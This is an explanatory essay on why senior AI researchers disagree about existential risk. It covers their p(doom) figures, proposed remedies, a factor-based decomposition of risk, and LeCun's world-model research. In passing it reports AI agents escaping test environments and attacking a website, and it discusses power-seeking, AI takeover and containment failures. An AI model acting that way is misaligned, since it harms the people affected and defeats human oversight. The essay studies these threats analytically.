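# Which beliefs explain where senior AI researchers stand on existential risk

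## What positions have senior AI researchers taken on existential risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. The idea is decades old, but since 2023 it has openly divided the people who built the technology. Some put the chance at one in ten or higher, while others with the same training, and in some cases the same prizes, say they do not worry about it at all.

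The systems in dispute are mostly neural networks, programs that learn by strengthening and weakening the connections between simulated neurons, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explained in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further on feedback and tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do roughly all the thinking work that people can, and superintelligence is a system much more capable than people at nearly all of that work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Many researchers fear that a failure of alignment could lead to a takeover, in which AI systems, rather than people, come to decide what happens in the world.

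A position on existential risk has two parts, which newspapers often conflate. The stated risk is the probability of existential catastrophe that a person gives in public, often called p(doom). This figure means little unless the person also specifies the time span and the outcome it covers. The remedy is what the person wants done, which may be anything from a ban on superintelligence to leaving researchers alone. Neither part determines the other. Some people want strict licensing despite giving a low probability, and some of those who run the companies building the most capable systems give a high one.

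### Twelve researchers

The views of twelve people cover most of the range of positions. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments. LeCun led AI research at Meta for years before founding AMI Labs in Paris. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Jürgen Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter invented long short-term memory, a network design used in much of the speech recognition and machine translation of the 2010s.

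Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Paul Christiano was one of the main inventors of training chatbots on human feedback, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and has taught machine learning to millions of people online. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is known for research on analogy and abstraction in people and machines. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University, and a prominent critic of large language models. He founded a machine learning company that Uber bought.

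### What they expect and what they want done

In 2023 Bengio told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic result at around 20%. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so his case now hardly depends on the exact figure. In March 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told Canada's House of Commons that companies must not deploy models that could evade human control, and that such models were "on the horizon". His warning is about future models, since the 2026 edition of his safety report found that deployed systems could not take control of humanity. He wants a different kind of AI as well as legal limits, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build systems that explain and predict but do not act on their own.

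Russell also describes the risk with an image rather than a figure, calling the present course of AI development Russian roulette, according to OKDiario's *Geoffrey Hinton, premio Nobel de Física 2024*. Bengio has used the same comparison. Russell proposes that, as with nuclear power, developers should have to prove before release that the chance of losing control is tiny.

The two company heads accept that the danger is real but continue to build AI. Amodei usually puts the risk at 10 to 25%, and he gave a figure of 25% at an event held by the news site Axios in September 2025. He is estimating the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, or of things going "really, really badly". That is broader than extinction, so his 25% and somebody else's 10% for extinction may be closer than they look. In September 2026 he published an essay, "We must pace the frontier", asking the industry to slow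 improvements to its models. According to Financial Express's summary, the dangers it lists range from cyberattacks and bioterrorism to swarms of AI agents commandeering the internet. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reported that the plan has three stages and that Anthropic would adopt the first on its own. Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast even then.

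Hassabis has declined to give a figure for the risk. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman only that it was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. In a note published a year later, he said AGI was just a few years away and called for a global watchdog led by the United States, according to Financial Express.

LeCun, by contrast, said in October 2026 that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), whose title is LeCun's verdict on Amodei. He had "zero concerns" about a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He blamed badly built test environments and people's poor grasp of security, so his remedy is better engineering. He has long argued that governments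 should regulate products and leave research open.

Ng took a softer line in *Existential Risk?* (2023), writing that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, but that his respect for Hinton and Bengio obliged him to keep an open mind and ask around. He has since steadily opposed laws that regulate AI models rather than their uses, and in July 2025 he regretted that the US Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Mitchell's best-known statement on the question came in a 2023 public debate in Toronto, where she and LeCun argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat and Bengio argued for it. She wants attention to go to the harms of existing systems and to better tests of what they can do.

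Marcus has called for stronger oversight than his estimate of the risk might suggest. In 2025 he raised his probability of doom from about 1% to about 3%, which is low compared with Amodei's. But in May 2023 he had already asked the US Senate for a safety review before wide release, modeled on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Hinton made the same request in November 2026, also citing the FDA.

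Sutton and Schmidhuber are hard to place on a scale of risk because they do not regard AI overtaking humans as a disaster. Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview that AI systems or machine-enhanced people will inevitably replace humans as the most powerful beings, and that people could take pride in this succession. Schmidhuber has for decades expected AI to spread through the universe and lose interest in humans, and in 2023 he dismissed calls to halt research as futile. Neither gives a probability of doom. Scoring both as "low risk" would group them with LeCun, even though he expects people to stay in charge.

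| Researcher | Latest stated risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Extinction within a decade: 10% "not unreasonable" (September 2026). AI destroying us, no time span: 1% (October 2026) | Independent approval before release; AI that cares about people |
| Bengio | No current figure; about 20% for catastrophe (2023) | No release of models that could evade control |
| Russell | No figure; "Russian roulette" | Proof of safety before release |
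| Christiano | Catastrophic loss of control within three years: 15% (September 2026) | Binding conditions on further scaling (2023) |
| Amodei | Things going very badly: 25% (2025) | A staged slowdown across the industry |
| Hassabis | "Non-zero", no figure (2025) | A global watchdog led by the US |
| LeCun | Not worried "at all" (October 2026) | Better engineering, open research |
| Ng | Sees no route to extinction (2023) | Regulation of uses, not models |
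| Mitchell | Denies an existential threat (2023) | Attention to present harms |
| Marcus | Doom: about 3% (2025) | Approval before release |
| Sutton | No figure; expects succession (2025) | Acceptance and preparation |
| Schmidhuber | No figure; expects AI to outgrow humans | No halt to research |

### Hinton's numbers

Hinton's figures run from 1% to more than 50%, and much of the spread comes from changes in the question. In a 2024 video, he said he personally put the existential threat above 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He said a figure that took account of everyone he knew would be 10 to 20%. The two figures are compatible because the higher one reflects only his own reasoning, while the lower one is what he is prepared to assert after giving weight to colleagues who disagree.

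Hinton's 10 to 20% figure then took on several meanings. In a December 2024 BBC radio interview, it was the chance of extinction within 30 years, although Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) described the outcome both as extinction and, more loosely, as "catastrophic consequences". In a 2025 CBS interview, it was the chance that AI systems "take over", which some people might survive. Hinton called it a "wild guess" there, and the only range he thought the experts could agree on was more than 1% and less than 99%, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Elsewhere, Fortune gave the same 10 to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humans after superintelligence arrives. Because that version is conditional on superintelligence arriving, someone who thought this had an even chance of happening in a given period would halve the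 figure to get the overall risk.

In September 2026 the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that nobody knew how to make a sensible one, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. The 10% figure came from Derbyshire's question and was already in circulation. An Anthropic researcher had resigned days earlier with a warning about extinction, and a senior colleague who stayed had put the risk above 10% within a decade.

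Hinton's newer estimate of 10% per decade sounds similar to his 2024 estimate of 10 to 20% over 30 years, but it can imply a much greater danger. If the danger were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would come to about 27% over 30 years, while his 2024 range would come to between 3.5% and 7% per decade. Hinton does not think the danger is constant, so this calculation is only an illustration. He also told the BBC that he now expected the decisive change in perhaps ten years or less, having once thought it 30 to 50 years away, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026).

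Six weeks later, on 21 October 2026, El País published an interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), with a headline reporting that Hinton was not a doomer and thought there was "a 1% chance it will destroy us". The Spanish headline, in El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026), has the same figure, so the 1% is not a translation error. The quoted sentence gives destruction as the outcome but gives no time span or condition. If Hinton meant the same thing as in September, he had adopted the number he called very foolish then.

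He may have meant the risk that would remain if people took the right precautions. That would fit an interview published two days earlier. International Business Times' *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reported that he said in it that humanity would be "toast" unless developers made AI systems care about people. Or he may have given a small number to reject the label "doomer". Both readings are guesses, but his later conduct does not suggest that he had stopped worrying. On 11 November he called Christiano's suggestion that a takeover could come within 18 months "terrifying" and said he would pass it on to a group of government leaders, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). The September answer is better evidence of his view because it covered a specific outcome and period, and Derbyshire made him confirm it.

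Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the 10 to 20% estimate as unscientific. Hinton replied that the point of giving numbers was to say that the risk is serious, and that nobody boards a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, as Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) reported. On that account, the figures are meant as warnings rather than as the output of a model.

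His recommendations have been steadier, at least through the autumn of 2026. He told The Guardian that companies should have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Infobae's *Quizás nos hubiera convenido no haberla desarrollado nunca* (2026) reported that he also backed a plan for mandatory testing from Finland's president, which 32 other countries support. He rules out giving up AI because he thinks its benefits are too great. At a science festival in Tenerife, he proposed building superintelligence with something like a mother's instinct towards her baby, according to Magdaleno's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). The instinct would be so deep that the system would not want to remove it even if it could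 rewrite its own code, but no one has shown how to build such a system.

### Christiano's two figures

By contrast, Christiano's numbers rose from 15% in September 2026 to "something like a coin flip" in November. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the 15% was his overall probability of a catastrophic loss of control within three years, while the coin flip was his estimate of an AI takeover if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes.

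Both estimates can be true. Suppose they cover the same outcome and the same three years. If the risk is 50% in the flat-out case and zero otherwise, an overall risk of 15% implies a 30% chance of the flat-out case. But Christiano also said that the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, so the risk in other cases cannot be zero, and the chance of the flat-out case must be below 30%. His published remarks don't make clear whether he expects somebody to intervene or grew more worried between September and November.

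He had shown the same sensitivity to wording in a 2023 blog post, where he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The larger figure also covered outcomes other than takeover, and either could be reported as his p(doom). He argued in the same year that companies should commit in advance to conditions for building larger models, as a step towards binding rules.

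### What the joint statements show

Three joint statements help check what researchers say in individual interviews, since everyone who signs endorses the same words. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best known, a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Six of the twelve signed: Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Christiano, Amodei and Hassabis. LeCun and Ng did not. Fortune (2023) described the signers as calling for urgent regulation, but the statement does not mention regulation. It also gives no probability or date, so Hinton could sign at the top of a list that included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom he said in 2026 he did not trust "at all", according to Infobae.

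The Future of Life Institute organised a much more demanding statement in October 2025. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. Amodei and Hassabis had signed the earlier one-sentence statement, which asked nothing specific of them, but they did not sign this one, which would have halted part of their companies' work. The signers did not all interpret the text the same way. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

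In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter on containment, the practice of keeping an AI system inside the computers where its developers mean it to run. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that the signers want an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures. A person could support this without believing that AI threatens human extinction. LeCun complained that the laboratories' test environments had leaked in the summer's incidents, but he drew no conclusion from this about humanity's survival.

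Signing a statement on AI risk is good evidence that a researcher agrees with it and is willing to say so publicly, but poor evidence of how likely they think disaster is, or why. Not signing is even weaker evidence of a researcher's views, since people may dislike the wording or the organisers, or may never have been asked.

### Four beliefs behind the positions

The figures and signatures don't show the reasoning behind them. Beliefs about four questions might explain it: how soon machines will surpass people at nearly all thinking work, how hard it is to make such machines do what people want, whether companies and governments will handle the technology responsibly, and whether it would be a loss if machines replaced people.

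## How can a position be broken into separate beliefs?

Three of the four beliefs are forecasts, and together they amount to an estimate of risk. Suppose AI causes an existential catastrophe only if three things happen. Machines surpass people at nearly all thinking work within some period (M), those machines pursue goals that nobody intended (U), and developers and governments fail to catch or contain the problem (F). The risk over that period, R, is then:

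R = P(M) × P(U given M) × P(F given M and U)

P(M) is the probability of M, and "given" means that a person estimates the later step assuming the earlier ones have happened. For example, someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive this century, but thinks people would struggle to control it if it did, has a low P(M) and a high P(U given M).

The fourth belief is a value judgement. Let L run from 0, for someone who sees no loss in machines replacing people, to 1, for someone who sees it as a complete loss. How much the prospect troubles a person is then:

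Concern = R × L

The formula covers only loss of control, so it leaves out dangers such as a terrorist using an obedient AI system to design a virus. A researcher who counts these dangers, as Amodei does, may state a risk well above R.

### An invented example

The three people in this table are invented, and so are their numbers.

| Person | P(M) | P(U given M) | P(F given M and U) | R | L | Concern |
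|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0018 | 1 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

A's risk estimate is 100 times B's. A's figure for alignment failure is 25 times B's, A's figure for institutional failure is 4 times B's, and 25 × 4 = 100. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which gives each belief a share of the gap. In base 10, log 100 = 2, log 25 ≈ 1.4 and log 4 ≈ 0.6, so alignment accounts for about 70% of the disagreement and institutions for about 30%. Timelines account for none of it, because A and B both gave 0.9.

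C agrees with A about everything that will happen and would give the same p(doom), but is a tenth as concerned. The two might well want different things done.

The shares are sensitive to very small numbers. Few people could say whether they believe 0.02 or 0.002. But if B had said 0.002, the gap would be a thousandfold and alignment's share would rise to 80%. If B had said zero, the gap would be infinite and the method would not work.

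### Earlier ways of dividing the question

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sorted experts into camps using two questions: when, if ever, AI will outperform people at all intellectual tasks, and whether that will be a good thing. He also put these questions to the public in an online poll, *Superintelligence survey* (2017). In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) called those who thought superhuman AI was hundreds of years away "techno-skeptics". His example was Ng, who had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. "Digital utopians" mostly expected human-level AI within 20 to 100 years and were almost sure the result would be good, a view that Sutton defended at a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. Russell belonged to the "beneficial-AI movement", which thought a good outcome was possible but not guaranteed and wanted safety research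 to start early. Tegmark used a fourth label, "Luddites", for people who were convinced of a bad outcome and opposed AI.

Tegmark noticed that the techno-skeptics and the digital utopians agreed on little except that nobody should worry. Ng and Sutton could both have given a low p(doom) for incompatible reasons. But Tegmark's second question, whether the arrival of superintelligence will be good, combines alignment, institutions and values. Someone who thinks engineers will easily control superintelligence would say it will be good, and so would someone who is happy for it to take over. They would be in the same place on his map, although the first person would consider the second's preferred future a catastrophe.

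Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the question more finely in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked whether AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world accurately enough to see what they could gain from power over people. He set out six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

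The result was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. He warned readers to treat the numbers as tentative. The lowest and highest inputs he found plausible gave results of about 1% and about 40%.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) compared their median answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The second column of this table shows roughly where each premise fits in the simpler formula.

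| Premise, assuming those above it | Belief | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | M | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | M | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | U | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | F | 65% | 25% |
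| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | F | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | L | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | | about 5% | about 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including alignment, but their estimate of the overall risk was about 25 times lower. Someone who saw only the totals would probably have guessed that they thought alignment was easy. By the logarithm method, the two premises about containment account for about 95% of the gap, and the last premise for another 27%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the superforecasters' greater worry about the first three premises counts for about −22%.

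People can also differ on whether to include value judgements in the probability, as the last row before the total shows. Carlsmith regarded the premise in that row as largely a matter of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Because he included it in the probability, person C would report a risk of 1.8% on his scheme and 18% on the simpler one, with the same beliefs.

Splitting a position into separate beliefs also shows which of them a given argument would change. Carlsmith's case relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for disempowerment needs a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Someone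 who accepted his argument would lower their estimates for unintended power-seeking and the resulting disempowerment, but would have no reason to expect superintelligence any later.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, wrote a much more pessimistic reply to Carlsmith. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* used a shorter version of the argument with three premises: that the systems become feasible, that unsafe ones are much easier to build than safe ones, and that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures for these were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

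Timelines account for only about 10% of the gap between them, alignment for about 35%, and the final premise for about 55%. But Soares said that most of his hope for survival came from the possibility that people had more time than he expected. In his estimates, 15 of the 23 percentage points he gave to avoiding this catastrophe came from the chance that the systems would not be feasible by 2070. So the belief that best explains why two people disagree may not be the one that would most reassure either of them.

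### Do the factors depend on one another?

If superintelligence arrives soon, researchers have less time to solve alignment, and legislators have less time to pass laws. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner list this time pressure among six reasons why alignment is hard, and attribute it to both short timelines and the race between AI companies (*The Economics of p(doom)*, 2026). Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

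The formula is still correct. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities holds however closely the events are connected, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The problem is using the shares to say which belief is responsible for a disagreement.

Another invented person, D, thinks there is a 50% chance that machines surpass people in the next ten years and a 40% chance that they do so in the twenty years after that. D puts the chance that alignment and containment both fail at 30% if this happens in the first period and 10% if it happens in the second. D's total risk over thirty years is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 19%. If disappointing results persuade D to move 20 percentage points from the first period to the second, the risk falls to 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 15%.

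D has changed only a timeline. But P(M) over the thirty years is still 90%, so the logarithm method attributes the resulting change in risk entirely to alignment and institutions. The method could also miss a difference in timelines between A and B. They both gave 0.9, but A might expect superintelligence in five years and B in twenty-five, and A might be more pessimistic about alignment for that reason. To check, one would have to ask them when in the period they expect it and whether more time would ease their worries.

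### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

The best-known example of this error comes from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

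Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, uses the case to explain what goes wrong. When people imagine that a surprising early stage has happened, they revise their view of the later stages less than they would if they had seen it happen. They also overlook other routes to the same result and tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that even slight underestimates compound. Someone who says 80% at each of six stages when the truth is 90% will get 26% instead of 53%. An argument that lists many separate routes to disaster can produce the opposite error, since modest probabilities for each route quickly add up.

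Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low partly for this reason. In the same exchange, Carlsmith answered that some outcomes do require several things to happen. For example, the chance that someone is struck by lightning during a shark attack, soon after winning the lottery, should be tiny. He thought that AI arriving, alignment being hard and people failing to solve it were separate enough to estimate separately.

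The three-premise version in Carlsmith's report comes to about 5%, the same as the six-premise version, so the number of stages seems to have made no difference. But this is weak evidence, because he had tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

The superforecasters provide a better test, because they also estimated the overall probability directly. They gave 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. Some of that difference may come from the arithmetic, since the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. Still, the difference suggests that the objection is right about six-stage estimates. The disagreement remains, though, because even the direct estimate was a fifth of Carlsmith's.

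A formula with three factors should suffer less from this than one with six. When comparing two people, an error that both make to the same degree cancels out. If A and B each understate a factor by half, A's risk estimate is still a hundred times B's. The comparison fails if only one of them understates the factor, as Soares suspected Carlsmith of doing.

### Working without the separate numbers

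A bigger obstacle is that most senior researchers who give a p(doom) never say what probabilities lie behind it. Growiec and Prettner tried to fill the gap with a formula of their own:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

p1 is the chance that AI able to beat people at every economically valuable task arrives within the period, and p2 is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. This could happen without a rebellion, because companies that kept slow human decision-makers would lose to companies that did not. p3 is the chance that the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. p4 is the chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot be corrected when those goals later turn out to be mistaken. The two halves of the formula represent the immediate and delayed routes to disaster.

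The economists then chose values that roughly reproduce the published estimates of well-known people. For Bengio they set all four factors at 0.5, which gives 19%. For Amodei they used 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 20%. For LeCun they used 0.5 for the arrival of the technology and 0.01 for the other three factors, which gives about 0.01%. For Hinton, who has given many figures, they used 50% and matched it with 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. A different figure would have required different values.

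Growiec and Prettner warn that these values are only illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people concerned. They knew of no study that had asked experts for the four numbers. Nobody can work out the four numbers from a person's p(doom) alone, because many combinations give the same total. If Bengio and Amodei swapped values, each would still have a p(doom) of about 20%, but Amodei's probability that the technology will arrive would fall from 100% to 50%.

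The alternative is to collect what each researcher has said about each belief and make only rough comparisons, such as whether one person expects superintelligence sooner than another. Wording matters here as much as it does for p(doom). The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's power-seeking systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith noted that the two definitions differ, but he was not sure the difference justified so large a gap.

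The evidence for a belief also has to be separate from the position the belief is meant to explain. LeCun's statements about how to build a controllable machine are better evidence of his view of alignment than his lack of worry is. If his lack of worry were the only reason to think he finds alignment easy, using that belief to explain his lack of worry would be circular.

Researchers whose beliefs have been established in this way can be compared in contrast pairs, meaning two people who agree on most of the four beliefs and differ on one or two. A and C are an ideal pair because only their values differ. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed on every premise, so they are a poor pair. Real pairs also differ in their employers, friends and temperaments, so one pair proves little. A belief becomes a more convincing explanation if, across several pairs, the same difference in that belief goes with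 the same difference in position.

Some of these other differences matter less when we compare one person's earlier and later views. Hinton's timeline, for example, has shortened by decades. If his estimate of the risk rose at the same time, that would be some evidence that timelines matter. But an impressive new model can both shorten a person's timeline and make them doubt that anyone could control its successors.

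## Do they disagree about how soon machines will surpass people?

They do, but they disagree less about dates than their public quarrels suggest. In November 2026 Hinton said that AI could become far more intelligent than people within three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Two months earlier LeCun told an audience in Paris that superhuman AI would probably emerge one day, but not in the next three years, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). A superhuman machine in 2031 would fit both forecasts. The two men differ much more about what kind of system it will be and how suddenly it will arrive.

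"Timeline" can mean a date for AGI, a view on whether large language models will lead to it, or a view on how quickly superintelligence will follow. A person's view on one of these doesn't necessarily imply a particular view on the others. Sutton, for example, considers language models a dead end, yet he said in July 2026 that AGI might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away, as 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. A dash in this table means the person has given no clear forecast.

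| Researcher | When AGI or something like it arrives | Are language models the route? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 3 to 10 years (November 2026) | Yes | AI rewrites its own code |
| Bengio | 5 to 10 years plausible, 3 possible (October 2025) | Expects no plateau (October 2025) | Fast progress if AI does AI research (2024) |
| Russell | Within his children's lifetimes (2019) | Not by scaling alone (March 2025) | — |
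| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (November 2026) | Yes | Perhaps ten years of progress in one |
| Amodei | Possibly 1 to 2 years (January 2026) | Yes | AI builds its successors |
| Hassabis | A few years (July 2026) | In large part (December 2025) | Unsure whether AI can improve itself without people (January 2026) |
| LeCun | Not within 3 years (September 2026) | No | Gradual progress |
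| Ng | Not soon (late 2025) | Not with today's methods | — |
| Mitchell | No date | Doubtful (February 2025) | — |
| Marcus | Not soon (September 2025) | No | — |
| Sutton | 5, 10 or even 20 years (July 2026) | No | — |
| Schmidhuber | Around 2040 (an old forecast) | Not alone | AI spreads into space |

Their forecasts differ partly because they define the goal differently. Amodei has in mind a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works through a computer. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, and he points out that no robot can yet do what a cat can, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. A machine could do nearly all human thinking work and still be clumsier than a cat. But LeCun rejects Amodei's forecast even by Amodei's definition. Amodei calls the system he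 expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and LeCun told a Paris conference in June 2026 that it would not exist the following year, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

### Why LeCun thinks text is not enough

Hinton has long argued that a language model cannot predict text well without understanding what the text is about. LeCun thinks the model mostly learns how people describe the world, and those descriptions leave out whatever people find too obvious to write down.

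He supports this with a calculation. The public internet holds about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, he said in Delhi in February 2026, which is roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. In earlier talks he had assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

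Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported LeCun making the same comparison in Paris in July 2026.

The comparison is striking but proves little by itself. A byte count doesn't measure how much anyone can learn from the data, and each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. People blind from birth also come to understand the physical world. Developers now train models on images and video as well as text, so a shortage of visual data need not last.

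LeCun's stronger argument is about how machines learn. A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 pieces of text, so it can give each possible next piece a probability. Video has too many possibilities to list. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. If a ball might roll left or right, a network trained to minimise its average error in each pixel will predict a faint smear on both sides. LeCun therefore wants researchers to abandon generative methods, which predict the data itself, when the aim is for machines to understand the real world.

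Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future and drawing it sharply. When OpenAI showed its generator Sora in 2024, LeCun argued that making a plausible clip is different from predicting what an action will cause.

He has also argued that long answers from language models are bound to go wrong. If each piece of text has an independent chance *e* of being a fatal mistake, an answer of *n* pieces has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of containing none. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of a thousand pieces would have only a 37% chance of containing no fatal mistake. The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are fatal. Models that reason in writing often notice a mistake and start again, so an early error need not ruin the answer.

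Researchers can partly test whether language models build an internal picture of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The training data included no images of the board, but the researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match. Mitchell reviewed this and later work in February 2025 and thought the evidence pointed to a large collection of local rules of thumb rather than a compact model of the game. That would explain why such systems can do well on familiar problems and fail on unusual ones, but it is quite different from LeCun's claim that they merely store knowledge.

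### How JEPA works

LeCun instead wants a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A machine with a good world model can plan by predicting the results of different actions, comparing them with its goal, and carrying out the action that comes closest.

His design for learning such a model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has three main parts. One network, an encoder, turns what the system has seen so far, *x*, into a list of numbers, *s*(*x*), that describes it in abstract form. Another encoder does the same for what comes next, *y*. A predictor then tries to work out the second list from the first, given any action *a* that the system took. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the error:

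Error = ‖Predictor(*s*(*x*), *a*) − *s*(*y*)‖²

The system only has to predict an abstract description of *y*, not *y* itself. If a car drives past a tree, the encoders can keep the car's position and discard the fluttering of the leaves, which is unpredictable and hardly matters. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* similarly describes the models AMI Labs is building as ignoring the noise in sensor data.

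Such a system can easily make perfect predictions without learning anything, by having both encoders turn every scene into the same list of numbers. Designers prevent this by penalising encoders whose output varies too little, or by making one encoder a slowly changing copy of the other.

In June 2025 a team at Meta that included LeCun released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm in laboratories it had no data from. Given a picture of the desired result, it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of attempts. This shows that the method works for simple handling of objects, but not that JEPA leads to human-level intelligence or that rival methods cannot.

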